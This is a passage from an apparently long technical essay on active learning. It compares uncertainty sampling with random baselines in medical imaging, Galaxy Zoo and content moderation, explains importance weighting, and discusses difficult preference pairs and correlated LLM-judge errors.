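All the methods in the table used the same number of labeled voxels at each budget, but the labeling didn't take the same amount of work. An expert can label a block of air at a glance but has to trace carefully where a tumor meets a kidney. Entropy sampling selects blocks like the latter because the model's predictions are least certain near boundaries. If it beats plain random sampling with the same number of voxels, part of the improvement may come from extra hours of expert work.

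To allow for this, the researchers counted only the foreground voxels that people labeled. They fitted a curve to each method's results:

score = F − (F − S) × e^(−γ(t − t₀))

F is the score with everything labeled, and S is the score at the start. t is the share of all foreground voxels that people have labeled, and it starts at t₀. The researchers call γ the foreground efficiency. A higher γ means that the method closes the gap to F with less labeled foreground.

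On the kidney scans with 1,000 blocks, γ was 6.2 for entropy and 9.7 for entropy with added noise. According to the fitted curves, entropy needs labels for another 11% of the foreground to close half the gap, while the noisy version needs about 7%. Entropy still produced the better final model with the same number of blocks, scoring 65.4 against 58.7, though each of its blocks took more work to label.

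Across the whole study, entropy had the worst foreground efficiency of the eight methods. Random sampling ranked well, so it is unclear how much effort active learning would have saved over it. However, a method can score well on this measure by labeling hardly any foreground, even if the resulting model is poor. The number of foreground voxels labeled is also only a proxy for labeling time. The experiments reused existing labels, so nobody timed an expert, and the smooth edge of a liver probably takes less time per voxel than the ragged edge of a tumor.

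The hidden labeling work weakens the case for choosing entropy sampling over plain random sampling more than the case for choosing it over improved random sampling, which also deliberately picks foreground. On the kidney scans, improved random sampling required about as much labeling as entropy sampling but produced a much worse model.

### The reply

In January 2026, largely the same team published a method that it says does beat the improved baseline (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline*). The team started with entropy and made two changes, one for each weakness the earlier study had found.

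The first change reserves about two-thirds of each batch for equal shares of every structure. To fill the share for the adrenal gland, say, the program ranks blocks by

entropy × predicted probability of adrenal gland

so it favors places where the model is unsure but suspects an adrenal gland. It fills the rest of the batch by entropy alone. The second change adds random noise to the scores and reduces it a hundredfold between the first round and the last. Early batches are therefore varied, while later ones concentrate on the hardest cases. The researchers call the method ClaSP PE.

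They tested it in 24 settings, combining the same four datasets and three budgets with two block sizes. They then tried it on four datasets they had not used to develop it, where written rules fixed all settings. The table shows average final Dice scores.

| Dataset | Plain random | Improved random | Entropy | ClaSP PE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 78.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| Abdomen, 15 organs | 38.5 | 67.7 | 44.3 | 60.1 |
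| Hippocampus | 88.3 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| Kidney, tumor and cyst | 41.3 | 43.7 | 51.9 | 57.4 |
| Average of the 24 settings | 61.7 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 72.8 |
| New: liver and liver tumor | 52.4 | 50.1 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| New: abdomen, 16 structures | 78.0 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 78.4 |
| New: teeth and jaw | 64.3 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 71.5 |
| New: breast lesions | 58.2 | 45.1 | 64.7 | 68.6 |

In the original 24 settings, ClaSP PE scored an average of 1.7 points higher than improved random sampling. Nearly all of that lead came from the kidney scans, where ClaSP PE was 13.6 points ahead. It was 7.6 points behind on the abdomen dataset and about level on the other two. Without the kidney scans, improved random sampling would have had the higher average. Improved random sampling also won about a fifth of the individual statistical comparisons against ClaSP PE, mostly on the abdomen dataset with small budgets.

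On the abdominal scans, 200 blocks shared among 15 organs come to about 13 per organ, compared with 67 per structure on the kidney scans. ClaSP PE can reserve blocks for the adrenal glands only if the model can already roughly recognize them, and with so few labels it often can't. With longer training, ClaSP PE lost 32% of the comparisons on the abdomen, down from 60%, but it still lost most of those with the smallest budget.

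The four new datasets are better evidence, since the researchers could not have adjusted the method to suit them. ClaSP PE never did significantly worse than either random method and won more than half the comparisons. But the written rules set the budget by the number of structures, so the new abdominal dataset had 250 blocks for each structure. None of the four tests had the shortage of labels under which the method had failed before.

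These results also count against the improved baseline, which scored 13 points below plain random sampling on breast lesions and slightly below it on the liver. Guaranteeing foreground seems to help when there are many organs to cover but hurt when the main difficulty is telling one kind of lesion from a varied background. So someone who chooses "sensible" random sampling also has to guess what suits the data. Plain entropy, which had looked unreliable in 2025, beat both random methods on all four new datasets.

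These results leave the sceptics' position weaker than it was in 2025. A carefully designed method matched or beat the improved baseline on seven of eight datasets, and beat it by a wide margin on three. But one team produced all the evidence, using one type of network and simulated labeling, and the method still fails when labels are scarcest.

### Cold start

A model is worst at choosing which examples people label at the start of a project, when each label matters most. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. The usual random starting set may be too small to prevent it.

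Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, measured the problem at a hospital in Seoul. They trained a model to find signs of diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, starting with 81 labeled images and adding 50 each round, the most that two ophthalmologists could realistically label. One method chose the images with the lowest average confidence. Another also used the variation between repeated predictions made with parts of the network switched off at random. A hybrid chose 70% of its images by low confidence and the rest at random.

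The scores below run from 0 to 1 and summarize how well the model found lesions. They are averages of three runs.

| Labeled images | Random | Low confidence | Confidence and variation | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 131 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 231 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 331 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 431 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 481 (all) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

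The first 50 random images raised the score by 0.11, while the first 50 chosen by either uncertainty method did not raise it. The researchers attribute this to the poorly trained model, whose confidence scores were too unstable to guide the choice. Random sampling was still ahead at 231 images, and the hybrid led only narrowly at 331.

Each method was run only three times, so the details are uncertain. The hybrid's final lead over random sampling, 0.40 to 0.36, was not statistically significant. At 131 images, scores varied a lot between runs for the two uncertainty methods but barely varied for random sampling. But only the early part of the table matters for a hospital that can run just two or three rounds.

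Kim and colleagues recommend starting with random sampling and switching later to the hybrid or variation-based method. ClaSP PE makes a similar transition gradually by reducing its noise. Neither provides a general rule for when a model is good enough to trust.

The same problem could affect human feedback. A reward model trained on a few hundred preference pairs may have scores too unstable to show which pairs are worth labeling. Developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, which should help, but the detector in Seoul was pretrained too, on ordinary photographs. The benefit probably depends on how closely the pretraining resembles the task, and a language model has at least been trained on a lot of text like the answers it must score. The validation paradox applies regardless of pretraining, because a developer who wants to compare selected pairs with random ones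 has to pay people to judge both.

### What would settle the question for one project

The easiest test uses existing labels. If a hospital has a fully labeled dataset from an earlier project, or can find a public one, it can hide the labels and simulate each method at the planned labeling budget. The dataset should resemble the new one in the number of structures, the size of the smallest structure and the variety of the background, since these affected the results above. The simulation should include improved random sampling, ideally in more than one version.

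If no such dataset exists, the hospital could run a small pilot. It would label a random starting set, add a batch chosen by the model to one copy and a random batch to another, and compare models trained on the two copies using a separate random test set. It should also time the experts, because the batch chosen by the model may take longer to label.

A pilot much smaller than the real project can be misleading. On the kidney scans, entropy was about one point behind improved random sampling with 200 blocks but 14 points ahead with 1,000. A hospital that rejected entropy after a 200-block pilot would have missed one of the largest gains in the study.

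A moderation team needs a model or a person to search for examples of something as rare as a hateful threat, because plain random sampling cannot supply enough of them. But a project with only a dozen labels per class has good reason to choose random sampling with guaranteed foreground if people can find the targets by eye.

Between these extremes, a pilot can detect only large effects. With 200 blocks from the kidney scans, repeated runs of the same method typically differed by about three points, so a comparison of single runs would need a gap of about nine points to be convincing. Such a pilot could detect a gain like the 13 points on the kidney scans, but not ClaSP PE's average lead of 1.7 points. If a project would need to detect a gain that small to justify the extra rounds and retraining, it may as well sample at random.

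## The case for choosing, but recording and correcting the choice

People who take the middle view think skewed labels do most of their harm when nobody can undo the skew. They would let a model favor some cases as long as the project can correct for it afterward. Pollsters do this when they interview extra people from a small region to study it, then give each of those people less weight in the national figures.

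### How weighting recovers the true rate

Suppose a platform has 10,000 new posts, 300 of which break its rules, and it can label 1,000 posts. A model's predictions are uncertain for 1,000 of the new posts, including 200 of the violations. The platform labels a random half of the uncertain posts and a random one in 18 of the others.

| | Uncertain posts | Other posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
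| Violations | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Selection probability | 1/2 | 1/18 | |
| Posts labeled | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Violations found, on average | 100 | 5.6 | 105.6 |
| Weight of each label | 2 | 18 | |
| Weighted violations | 200 | 100 | 300 |

About 10.6% of the labeled posts break the rules, more than three times the true rate for all posts. Importance weighting counts each labeled post from the uncertain group as two posts and each one from the other group as 18, because their chances of being selected were 1/2 and 1/18. The weighted total is 300 violations in 10,000 posts, or 3%.

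This works for any set of probabilities above zero. Let y be 1 if a post breaks the rules and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be its selection probability. The post adds y/p to the total if the platform labels it and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is

p × (y/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = y

The probability cancels out, so poor model scores don't bias the estimate as long as the platform knows the probabilities it used. The same argument applies if y is a model's error on each case, so a project can also use the weights in training.

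In this example, the skewed sample is better than a random one. It contains about 106 violations to learn from, compared with 30 in a random sample of 1,000. The weighted estimate is also slightly more precise, with a typical error of 0.43 percentage points instead of 0.51.

### Cases with no chance of selection

If the platform never samples the second group, the estimate misses that group's 100 violations and falls to 2%. Weighting cannot correct this, because the weight would be 1/0 and there are no labels to multiply by it.

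Ordinary uncertainty sampling has this problem. A project that ranks the pool by score and labels the top 1,000 gives those cases a selection probability of 1 and all others 0. The labeled cases all get a weight of 1, so weighting changes nothing. If the top 1,000 are the uncertain posts above, the labels show that at least 200 posts break the rules, but the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 92%. Discrepant analysis, a practice in clinical testing that rechecks only the samples on which two tests disagree, has a similar problem.

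Very small probabilities cause a different problem because they make the estimate vary widely from sample to sample. Suppose the platform labels only 50 of the 9,000 other posts, or one in 180. The estimate is still correct on average, but about 57% of the time those 50 posts will include no violations, and the platform will estimate a rate of about 2%. If they include one, it counts as 180 violations and the estimate rises to about 3.8%. If they include two, the estimate is about 5.6%.

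A heavily weighted case can also distort a classifier. Van Tulder and Loog built a dataset with two dense clusters surrounded by a ring of outliers, each with the opposite label to its nearest cluster. One type of classifier did consistently worse with weighted, actively chosen labels than with random ones, often because of a single heavily weighted outlier. The researchers had to tune the number of outliers carefully to produce this effect, so it may be uncommon. More generally, they note that weights can correct the average but cannot add detail where the project has few labels.

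### Importance-weighted active learning

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, turned this idea into a learning algorithm. It considers cases one at a time:

1. Calculate a selection probability p for the new case, using the labels collected so far.
2. Flip a coin that comes up heads with probability p. On heads, request the label and store the case with weight 1/p. On tails, skip it.
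3. Choose the classifier with the lowest weighted error on the stored cases.

If p never falls below a fixed minimum, the algorithm is guaranteed to approach the best classifier of the type it is using. Plain uncertainty sampling has no such guarantee, as Dasgupta and Hsu's four-group example showed. With a minimum of one in ten, the learner in that example would request labels for at least a tenth of the group it had been ignoring. Each of those labels would count as up to ten, so the learner's mistakes in that group would show up at their true frequency.

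The guarantee weakens as the minimum shrinks. Suppose the learner is choosing among H classifiers and has seen T cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted estimate of every classifier's error is within this distance of the truth:

(√2 / minimum p) × √((ln H + ln(2/δ)) / T)

Halving the minimum probability doubles the possible error. In the worst case, the algorithm needs 2/p² times as many labels as ordinary learning, where p is the minimum probability. If p is 0.1, it needs 200 times as many.

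Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore suggest setting p more carefully. The algorithm keeps every classifier whose weighted error is close to the best so far, and sets p to the largest difference in error between any two of them on the new case. If the remaining classifiers nearly agree about a case, p is tiny and the weight is huge, but the label makes almost no difference to which classifier is best. Their errors on the case differ by at most p, so dividing that difference by p never gives more than 1.

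In a test on handwritten 3s and 5s, this version requested fewer than a third of the labels and matched a learner that saw all of them. The researchers also tried a simpler version, which set p from the disagreement among ten decision trees and kept p at 0.1 or higher. The table shows its results on five standard datasets.

| Dataset | Labels requested | Error with weighting | Error with every label |
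|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 40% | 14.1% | 14.5% |
| Printed letters | 75% | 13.8% | 13.0% |
| Diabetes | 67.6% | 23.3% | 26.4% |
| Spam email | 44.2% | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Yeast proteins | 82.2% | 28.8% | 28.6% |

The error rates are mostly similar. The largest gap, on the diabetes data, is about seven of the 230 test cases. But the reduction in labels is small compared with the 500-fold reduction that Lewis and Gale reported for news headlines. The table also compares the algorithm only with a learner that had every label, so we cannot tell whether a random 40% of the census data would have done as well.

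### Why correcting the skew can hurt a neural network

Most projects don't consider cases one at a time. They choose repeatedly from a fixed pool, and once they have labeled a case they can't choose it again. Simple 1/p weights are then wrong, because p refers to a pool that keeps shrinking. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that allow for this. If the pool has N cases and the project will label M of them, the case it picks in position m gets the weight

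1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

where q is the probability of picking that case from those still in the pool. If every remaining case is equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is exactly 1. When M is much smaller than N, a case that was twice as likely as average gets a weight of about one half.

These weights still require every case to have some chance of being picked. Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to add randomness to a method that always picks the top-scoring case. The project can convert the scores into probabilities, so that high-scoring cases are more likely to be picked but any case can be. Or it can usually pick the top case and occasionally pick one at random, much as OpenAI ran a random stream alongside its other two.

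Occasional random picks meet the mathematical requirement but may not help much. Say a project labels 100 cases from a pool of 10,000 and picks at random one time in ten. By the formula above, a random pick gets a weight of about 10, while the model's top pick gets 0.01 or less. The corrected estimate then depends almost entirely on about ten random labels. Choosing cases with probabilities that vary smoothly with the model's scores can make better use of the other 90 labels.

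Farquhar and colleagues tested the weights on a simple model and a flexible one. The simple model was a straight line fitted to data that did not lie on a line. Active selection favored unusual points, which pulled the line toward them. Weighting brought the line close to the one that labeling the whole pool would have produced.

The flexible model was a neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained on images of handwritten digits with uneven classes and some wrong labels. The weights removed the bias from the estimated error without making the estimate noisier, but training with them made the network slightly worse. In three variations, including one with pictures of clothing instead of digits, using the weights gave similar or slightly worse results.

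The researchers attribute this to two biases that had been canceling out. A flexible network fits its training data better than new data, so its training error is too low. Active selection picks hard cases, which make the training error too high. If the two biases are about the same size, correcting only the one from selection leaves the network free to overfit. The correction does little harm to a straight line, which cannot overfit much. A straight line also can't fit every point, so the weights determine which points it fits most closely. The weights matter less for a network, which can often fit both common and unusual cases because each mainly affects its predictions nearby.

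This explanation is in doubt. Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested a type of network that overfits very little. If Farquhar and colleagues were right, it should have benefited from the correction, but it did not. Murray and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between bias and variance explains both sets of results. Neither group found that weighting improved a neural network.

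So the middle view is more convincing as advice about keeping records than as advice about training. Farquhar and colleagues still recommend weights for models that are unlikely to overfit, and for evaluating a finished model. A project that has recorded its selection probabilities can, for example, use them in evaluation and ignore them in training. But few projects seem to consider the bias. Farquhar and colleagues checked 15 highly cited papers on active learning for images, and found that only two mentioned it and neither corrected it.

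### Galaxy Zoo's 6,939 galaxies

Galaxy Zoo, which asks members of the public to classify galaxies online, shows how useful a good record can be, even without weights. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues, 2021) describes a catalog of about 314,000 galaxies from a survey of the southern sky. Volunteers answered questions about each image, beginning with whether the galaxy was smooth or had features such as spiral arms. Having 40 volunteers look at every galaxy would have taken about eight years.

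In June 2019, partway through the last of three campaigns, the team let a model decide which galaxies would get the full 40 classifications. Each round worked as follows:

1. The team retrained the model on all the galaxies in the campaign that volunteers had fully classified.
2. A program drew 32,768 galaxies at random from those still waiting.
3. The program ranked these galaxies by the disagreement score, using repeated predictions of the volunteers' answers to the opening question with parts of the network switched off.
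4. The top 1,000 went to volunteers, who took between one and four weeks to classify them.

The model chose 6,939 galaxies in this way from a remaining pool of 199,496. The others got about five classifications each. The chosen galaxies were far more likely to have visible features than those classified earlier, and they looked slightly larger.

The team drew a random subset each time, partly to save computation and partly because it had found that the galaxies with the highest scores were often so strange that the model might not learn much from them.

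This random step does not make weighting possible. In the first round, each galaxy had about a 16% chance of being in the subset, but only the top 3% of the subset went to volunteers. A galaxy that the model ranked near the middle of the pool therefore had practically no chance of selection, and no weight could make the chosen galaxies represent it. Walmsley and colleagues say the method has "an unknown selection function".

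The catalog has labels instead of weights, and they show how each galaxy came to be classified. A user who wants a random sample of galaxies with many classifications from this campaign should exclude every galaxy whose "random_selection" value is false. The table shows what this removes.

| Group in the catalog | Galaxies | Why it is not random |
|---|---|---|
| active_priority | 6,939 | The model chose them for 40 classifications |
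| active_baseline | About 192,600 | They are what remained of the pool, with about five classifications each |
| targeted | 1,145 | Another research project asked for extra classifications |
| calibration | 651 | The team used them to test new questions against expert answers |

Users have to remove both the galaxies the model chose and the baseline group, because that group consists of galaxies the model passed over. That leaves roughly 50,000 of the campaign's 253,286 galaxies. Volunteers received even these in the order of an older catalog, so treating them as random assumes that the order was unrelated to their shapes.

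Without the labels, users could not reliably identify the model's choices. Galaxies from before June 2019 also have about 40 classifications, and nearly 15,000 have more because the team accidentally uploaded them more than once.

Walmsley and colleagues followed their own advice when they checked whether spiral galaxies with larger central bulges have more tightly wound arms. They first used volunteer classifications, but only those made before active learning began, which left 5,378 suitable galaxies. They then used their model's predictions for the whole catalog, which gave them 43,672 suitable galaxies. They found no correlation in either set.

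Active learning had been complicated to set up, and without a clear final comparison with random selection, the team could not say whether it had improved the model. Users can therefore learn from the catalog how to avoid the skew, but not whether active learning helped enough to justify it.

The labels have already outlasted the model that helped choose them. *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy* (2026) trains new models on labels from the same campaign and attributes the galaxies with more than 30 votes to active learning. But most of the catalog's 59,337 galaxies with at least 30 classifications were classified before active learning began, so a record of how galaxies were chosen only helps if later users read it closely.

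### What later Galaxy Zoo releases did

The next campaign went back to random selection. In *Galaxy Zoo DESI*, Walmsley, Géron and colleagues (2023) report that volunteers classified about 105,000 galaxies between November 2020 and October 2022. Because the sample was random, the team could use part of it to test how well models would do on the full catalog of 8.7 million.

The researchers also compared models trained on 96,000 galaxies from the earlier campaigns with models trained on 96,000 of the new ones. The earlier galaxies produced better models. They were closer and easier to see in detail, which probably explains the difference better than active learning does, because the model had chosen only about 2% of them.

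Active learning then returned in a different form. *Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn* (2025) describes a campaign in which at least 40 volunteers classified each of the first 16,671 images. For the next 30,676, a model determined when to stop collecting classifications. It retired an image once it predicted with 90% confidence that fewer than a fifth of volunteers would see features in it. The model retired 77.8% of these images early, including 528 that no volunteer had seen. Images in this set needed an average of 14 classifications instead of 40.

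The images retired early still contained gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them. Volunteers using a phone app searched 22,587 of these images. Of the 57 lenses that the campaign found and no other search had, 21 came from the app. Users can at least tell the two sets of images apart, since the first are PNG files and the second are JPEGs.

For images from the Euclid space telescope, the project published a rule based on size and brightness. Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, used it to define a set of 195,716 galaxies suitable for volunteers. Volunteers classified 114,000 Euclid galaxies, according to *Euclid* (2026). The catalog also includes model predictions for 184,395 smaller and fainter galaxies outside the rule. A column marks these galaxies, and the researchers say they cannot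 make any claim about the model's accuracy on them because volunteers did not label them. Anyone can reapply the rule, but it is much harder to reproduce the rankings of a model that the team retrained every few weeks.

### Recording the odds for preference pairs

Developers could apply the same method to human feedback. They would give every preference pair some chance of going to a person, save that probability with the judgment, and multiply the pair's contribution to the training loss by its weight. This works for a reward model or for DPO. They would have to save the probabilities when they select the pairs, because a later version of the reward model would score the pairs differently.

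The experiments with small networks give little reason to expect these weights to improve training. That result may not carry over to a language model with billions of parameters and many thousands of preference pairs, so a developer should compare weighted and unweighted training before relying on the correction. Weights are more clearly useful for measurement. If people mostly judge pairs that an LLM judge finds difficult, the raw labels will exaggerate how often people disagree with the judge, just as they exaggerated the rate of violations above.

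Weights can only make the labeled pairs representative of the pool that the developer sampled from. If the language model never wrote a certain kind of answer, no pair in the pool contained it, so its selection probability was zero. Training also changes what the model writes, so weights from an earlier round apply to answers that it may no longer give. To find out how people judge the updated model, the developer needs labels for a new sample of its answers.

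## Do uncertain cases teach the model, or mostly add disagreement?

Advocates of uncertainty sampling argue that labels near the boundary between classes carry the most information. They can cite Prabhu and colleagues, who found that the texts a model was uncertain about included up to 86% of the cases that determine a classifier's boundary. Critics reply that many of these cases are unclear to people too. A project that chooses cases by its model's uncertainty may then pay experts to label outliers, poor images and cases where the label depends on who gives it.

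Both sides are describing real cases. A model can be unsure for several reasons, and an uncertainty score mixes them together.

| Why the model is unsure | Example | Do people agree on the label? | What more labels do |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has seen too few similar cases | A new slang insult | Usually | Teach the model |
| It lacks an ability the task needs | A question about a street sign, for a model that cannot read | Usually | Little, until someone builds a better model |
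| The case leaves out what would settle it | A threat that may be a joke, without the thread | No | Show how people split |
| The case is damaged or irrelevant | A pen mark on a microscope slide | Usually | Teach the model about pen marks |

Uncertainty sampling helps if most of the uncertain cases are unfamiliar but learnable. The disagreement score BALD is supposed to pass over ambiguous cases, but it can still select cases because of pen marks, since the models in an ensemble can disagree about those too.

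### Questions that the models could not learn

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested eight active learning methods on models that answer questions about photographs. They used five models and four datasets, the largest of which had a pool of 900,000 questions. They also varied the size of the starting set from 5% to 50% of the pool, in case a poor start was holding the methods back. The methods showed little or no improvement over random sampling, and some did worse.

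To find out why, the researchers trained a model on the whole pool and tracked how much probability it gave to each correct answer during training. For 25% to 30% of the questions, the probability stayed low throughout. The active learning methods picked many of these questions early and moved on to easier ones only as the hard ones ran low.

The researchers called these questions collective outliers, meaning groups of examples that resemble one another but differ from the rest of the data. Some asked for a word written on a car. Others needed outside knowledge, such as what a symbol on a car's hood stands for, or several steps of reasoning. A few kinds had no single right answer, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. All 100 hard examples the researchers sampled fell into groups like these, and labeling errors were rare.

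When the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly outliers, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random sampling. Removing a quarter helped less, and removing a tenth helped even less. This is good evidence that the outliers caused the failure, but it doesn't show a project how to fix the problem. The researchers found the outliers by training on every label in the pool, and a project with a labeling budget doesn't have all those labels. The half they removed must also have included many questions that were not outliers.

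The critics were therefore right that uncertain cases can teach a model very little. Human disagreement explains only part of this, since most people can read a word on a car but the models of 2021 could not. Current models can read text in photographs, so some of the same questions might now be worth labeling, though the question about the shelf would still have several answers.

### Pen marks and disputed tissue

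Damaged cases are another problem in medical images. In *Focused Active Learning for Histopathological Image Classification*, Schmidt, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trained models to grade prostate cancer from small patches of microscope slides. The slides contained pen marks, folded tissue, blood and ink. Some patches showed tissue that even specialists grade differently.

The researchers designed a selection score with three parts. The first raises the score of patches with high epistemic uncertainty, which labels can remove, and gives extra weight to rare, severe grades. The second lowers the score for aleatoric uncertainty, which labels cannot remove. The third lowers it for outliers, patches whose surroundings are much less crowded than their neighbors' surroundings, because these are probably artifacts.

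Schmidt and colleagues' active learning method reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 with 4,400 labeled patches, less than 1% of those available. They found that ambiguous patches and artifacts "distracted" the other active learning methods, which performed worse. However, their method estimates ambiguity from the model's own predictions, which is no substitute for having several pathologists grade each patch.

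They also argue that it is wasteful to label artifacts, because artifacts vary too much for a model to learn them all. They would rather have a model that recognizes tissue well and has low confidence on everything else. That may be right for slides, but it is not a general rule. On the kidney scans discussed earlier, labels for confusing background helped entropy sampling succeed.

Kim and colleagues, who studied retinal photographs in Seoul, write that selecting images a model is uncertain about means selecting ones that expert graders dispute. They infer this from earlier research on how much graders vary. But in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) found that a model trained specifically to predict disagreement between doctors did better than one that derived it from a classifier's output. This suggests that a classifier's uncertainty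 doesn't fully capture the disagreement. A hospital could use the specialized model to screen out disputed images, but training it would first require several doctors to label the same images.

### Tweets that divide classifiers and people

The clearest numbers come from content moderation. For *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) collected 400,000 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter. Five classifiers, trained on slightly different mixes of the same older dataset, labelled each tweet as offensive or not. All five agreed on about 92% of tweets, while they split four to one on 5% and three to two on 3%.

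The researchers then took roughly equal numbers from each of these groups and paid five people to judge each tweet. They discarded the work of anyone who did poorly on tweets with clear answers. The table, calculated from their published counts for 10,753 tweets, shows how people voted.

| Classifiers' vote | Tweets | People unanimous | People split 4–1 | People split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 4,022 | 53% | 26% | 21% |
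| 4–1 | 3,360 | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| 3–2 | 3,371 | 35% | 31% | 34% |

People were more divided over tweets that divided the classifiers, but they were still unanimous on about a third of them. The top row makes the difference look too small, because the researchers deliberately included equal numbers of tweets that the classifiers called offensive and tweets they called harmless. After weighting the groups to match the whole collection, they estimated that about 12% of all the tweets would split people three to two. Choosing the tweets that most divided the classifiers nearly tripled that share.

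Leonardelli and colleagues report a correlation of 0.51 between agreement among the classifiers and agreement among the people, but the table shows a weaker link. The counts give 0.51 if we score both sets of votes from unanimously harmless to unanimously offensive, so the figure largely reflects whether people and classifiers labelled the same tweets offensive. If we compare only how divided the votes were, the correlation falls to about 0.16.

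Disputed tweets also made poor training data. The researchers trained classifiers on 900 tweets at a time and measured them by F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Training on tweets with unanimous labels gave a score of 0.75, and training on tweets with three-to-two labels gave 0.64. Replacing the three-to-two labels with random ones lowered the score to 0.51, so the majority's view did contain some information. But adding the 900 disputed tweets to 1,800 clearer ones did not improve the score, which went from 0.755 to 0.745.

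These results allow a rough estimate of how many useful labels disagreement removes. If disputed labels teach a model nothing, 1,000 labels from a random sample would include about 880 useful ones, while 1,000 from tweets that divided the classifiers would include about 660. To make up the difference, each useful label in the second sample would have to teach the model about a third more than one in the random sample. The loss of useful labels could cancel out a modest gain like those on some medical scans, but it is small next to the gains that moderation teams get when almost all random posts are harmless.

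Better labelers would not have resolved most of the disputes. The researchers read the disputed tweets and found missing context, anger with no clear target and many rhetorical questions. They concluded that people had interpreted the tweets differently in good faith. Markov and colleagues warn that a majority vote on such cases may override minority opinions.

### Difficult preference pairs

Something similar seems to happen when developers train language models on preferences. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that models trained with DPO improved when the most difficult preference pairs were missing. They measured difficulty in three steps:

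1. Split the preference pairs randomly in half and train a model on each half.
2. Use each model to score the pairs in the half it did not see. The score is the loss, −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference.
3. Repeat with two more random splits and average each pair's losses.

They then trained a new model on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The table shows how often the resulting models beat GPT-4 Turbo on a standard set of prompts, with and without a correction for answer length.

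| Model | All pairs | Easiest half | All pairs, length-corrected | Easiest half, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 25.3% | 18.2% | 24.9% |

Discarding difficult pairs produced large gains, but larger models could use more of them. On a smaller dataset, a model with 3 billion parameters did best with the easiest 64% of the pairs, and one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%. Gao and colleagues conclude that difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity, which resembles the problem with the photographs that contained text.

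They also tested whether the difficult pairs were mislabeled by reversing the preference in the hardest 40%. This did not help, but the test can only rule out that most of those pairs were mislabeled. If half of them were, reversing them all would correct that half and make the other half wrong. The researchers say that two of the three hardest pairs they print are mislabeled. In one, the prompt asked for punctuation in a travel headline, but the recorded preference was for a long description of the Alaskan coast over the correctly punctuated headline.

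This tests uncertainty sampling only indirectly, because the researchers needed the label to calculate the loss. A pair has a loss of 0.05 if the model gave the recorded preference a 95% chance, 0.69 at 50% and 3.0 at 5%. The hardest pairs are therefore the ones where the model gave the opposite label a high probability, while uncertainty sampling would pick the pairs near 50%. Removing the hardest half probably still removes many of the pairs near 50%. If the model predicted 70% of the preferences correctly, the hardest half would be the 30% it got wrong and the 20% it got right with the least confidence.

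Dropping difficult pairs also lowered Mistral's score on a test of school mathematics, from 30.4% after ordinary DPO to 14.5% after training on the easiest half. Some of the fall came from correct answers in the wrong format. But many of the difficult pairs involved calculation, and a model trained on the easiest 60% scored 28.6%, so the extra tenth of the data apparently taught it something.

### Errors that repetition removes

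When labelers make independent mistakes, a project can reduce errors by asking more people to label each item and taking the majority answer. If each person has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong label, the majority of five people will be wrong about 16% of the time, and the majority of nine about 10%.

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, studied how to spend such repeat labels. They ranked cases by

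priority = loss on the current label − entropy of the model's prediction

A case ranks high if the model confidently predicts a label different from its current one. Ambiguous cases rank below clear mistakes, and cases that already seem to have the right label come last. New readers then label each case in turn until one answer has a majority. In a simulation with 26,600 chest X-rays, 12.7% of which had wrong labels, this approach raised the share of correct labels to 90% with a third as many repeat labels as choosing cases at random.

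Ambiguous cases rank below clear mistakes because they take more readings to fix. Suppose an X-ray has a wrong yes-or-no label, and each new reader is right with probability p. The first new reader must disagree with the old label and a second must break the tie, so the chance of a correction is p². The second reader is needed only if the first disagrees, so the average number of new readings is 1 + p. Each correction therefore takes an average of (1 + p)/p² readings, which is about 2.2 for a clear image with p = 0.95 and 4.4 for a murky one with p = 0.6. A project that selects cases by uncertainty and then repeats their labels will tend to use the most readings on the labels that are hardest to correct.

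Repetition does nothing about errors that labelers share. If everyone prefers the longer answer regardless of its quality, nine people will make the same mistake as one. LLM judges are especially prone to this. *CARE* (2026) points out that methods for combining several judges typically assume independent errors, although features such as wordiness and formality can sway all of the judges at once. By the standard formula, n judges whose errors have a correlation of r are worth

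n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two.

### Choosing pairs for a biased judge

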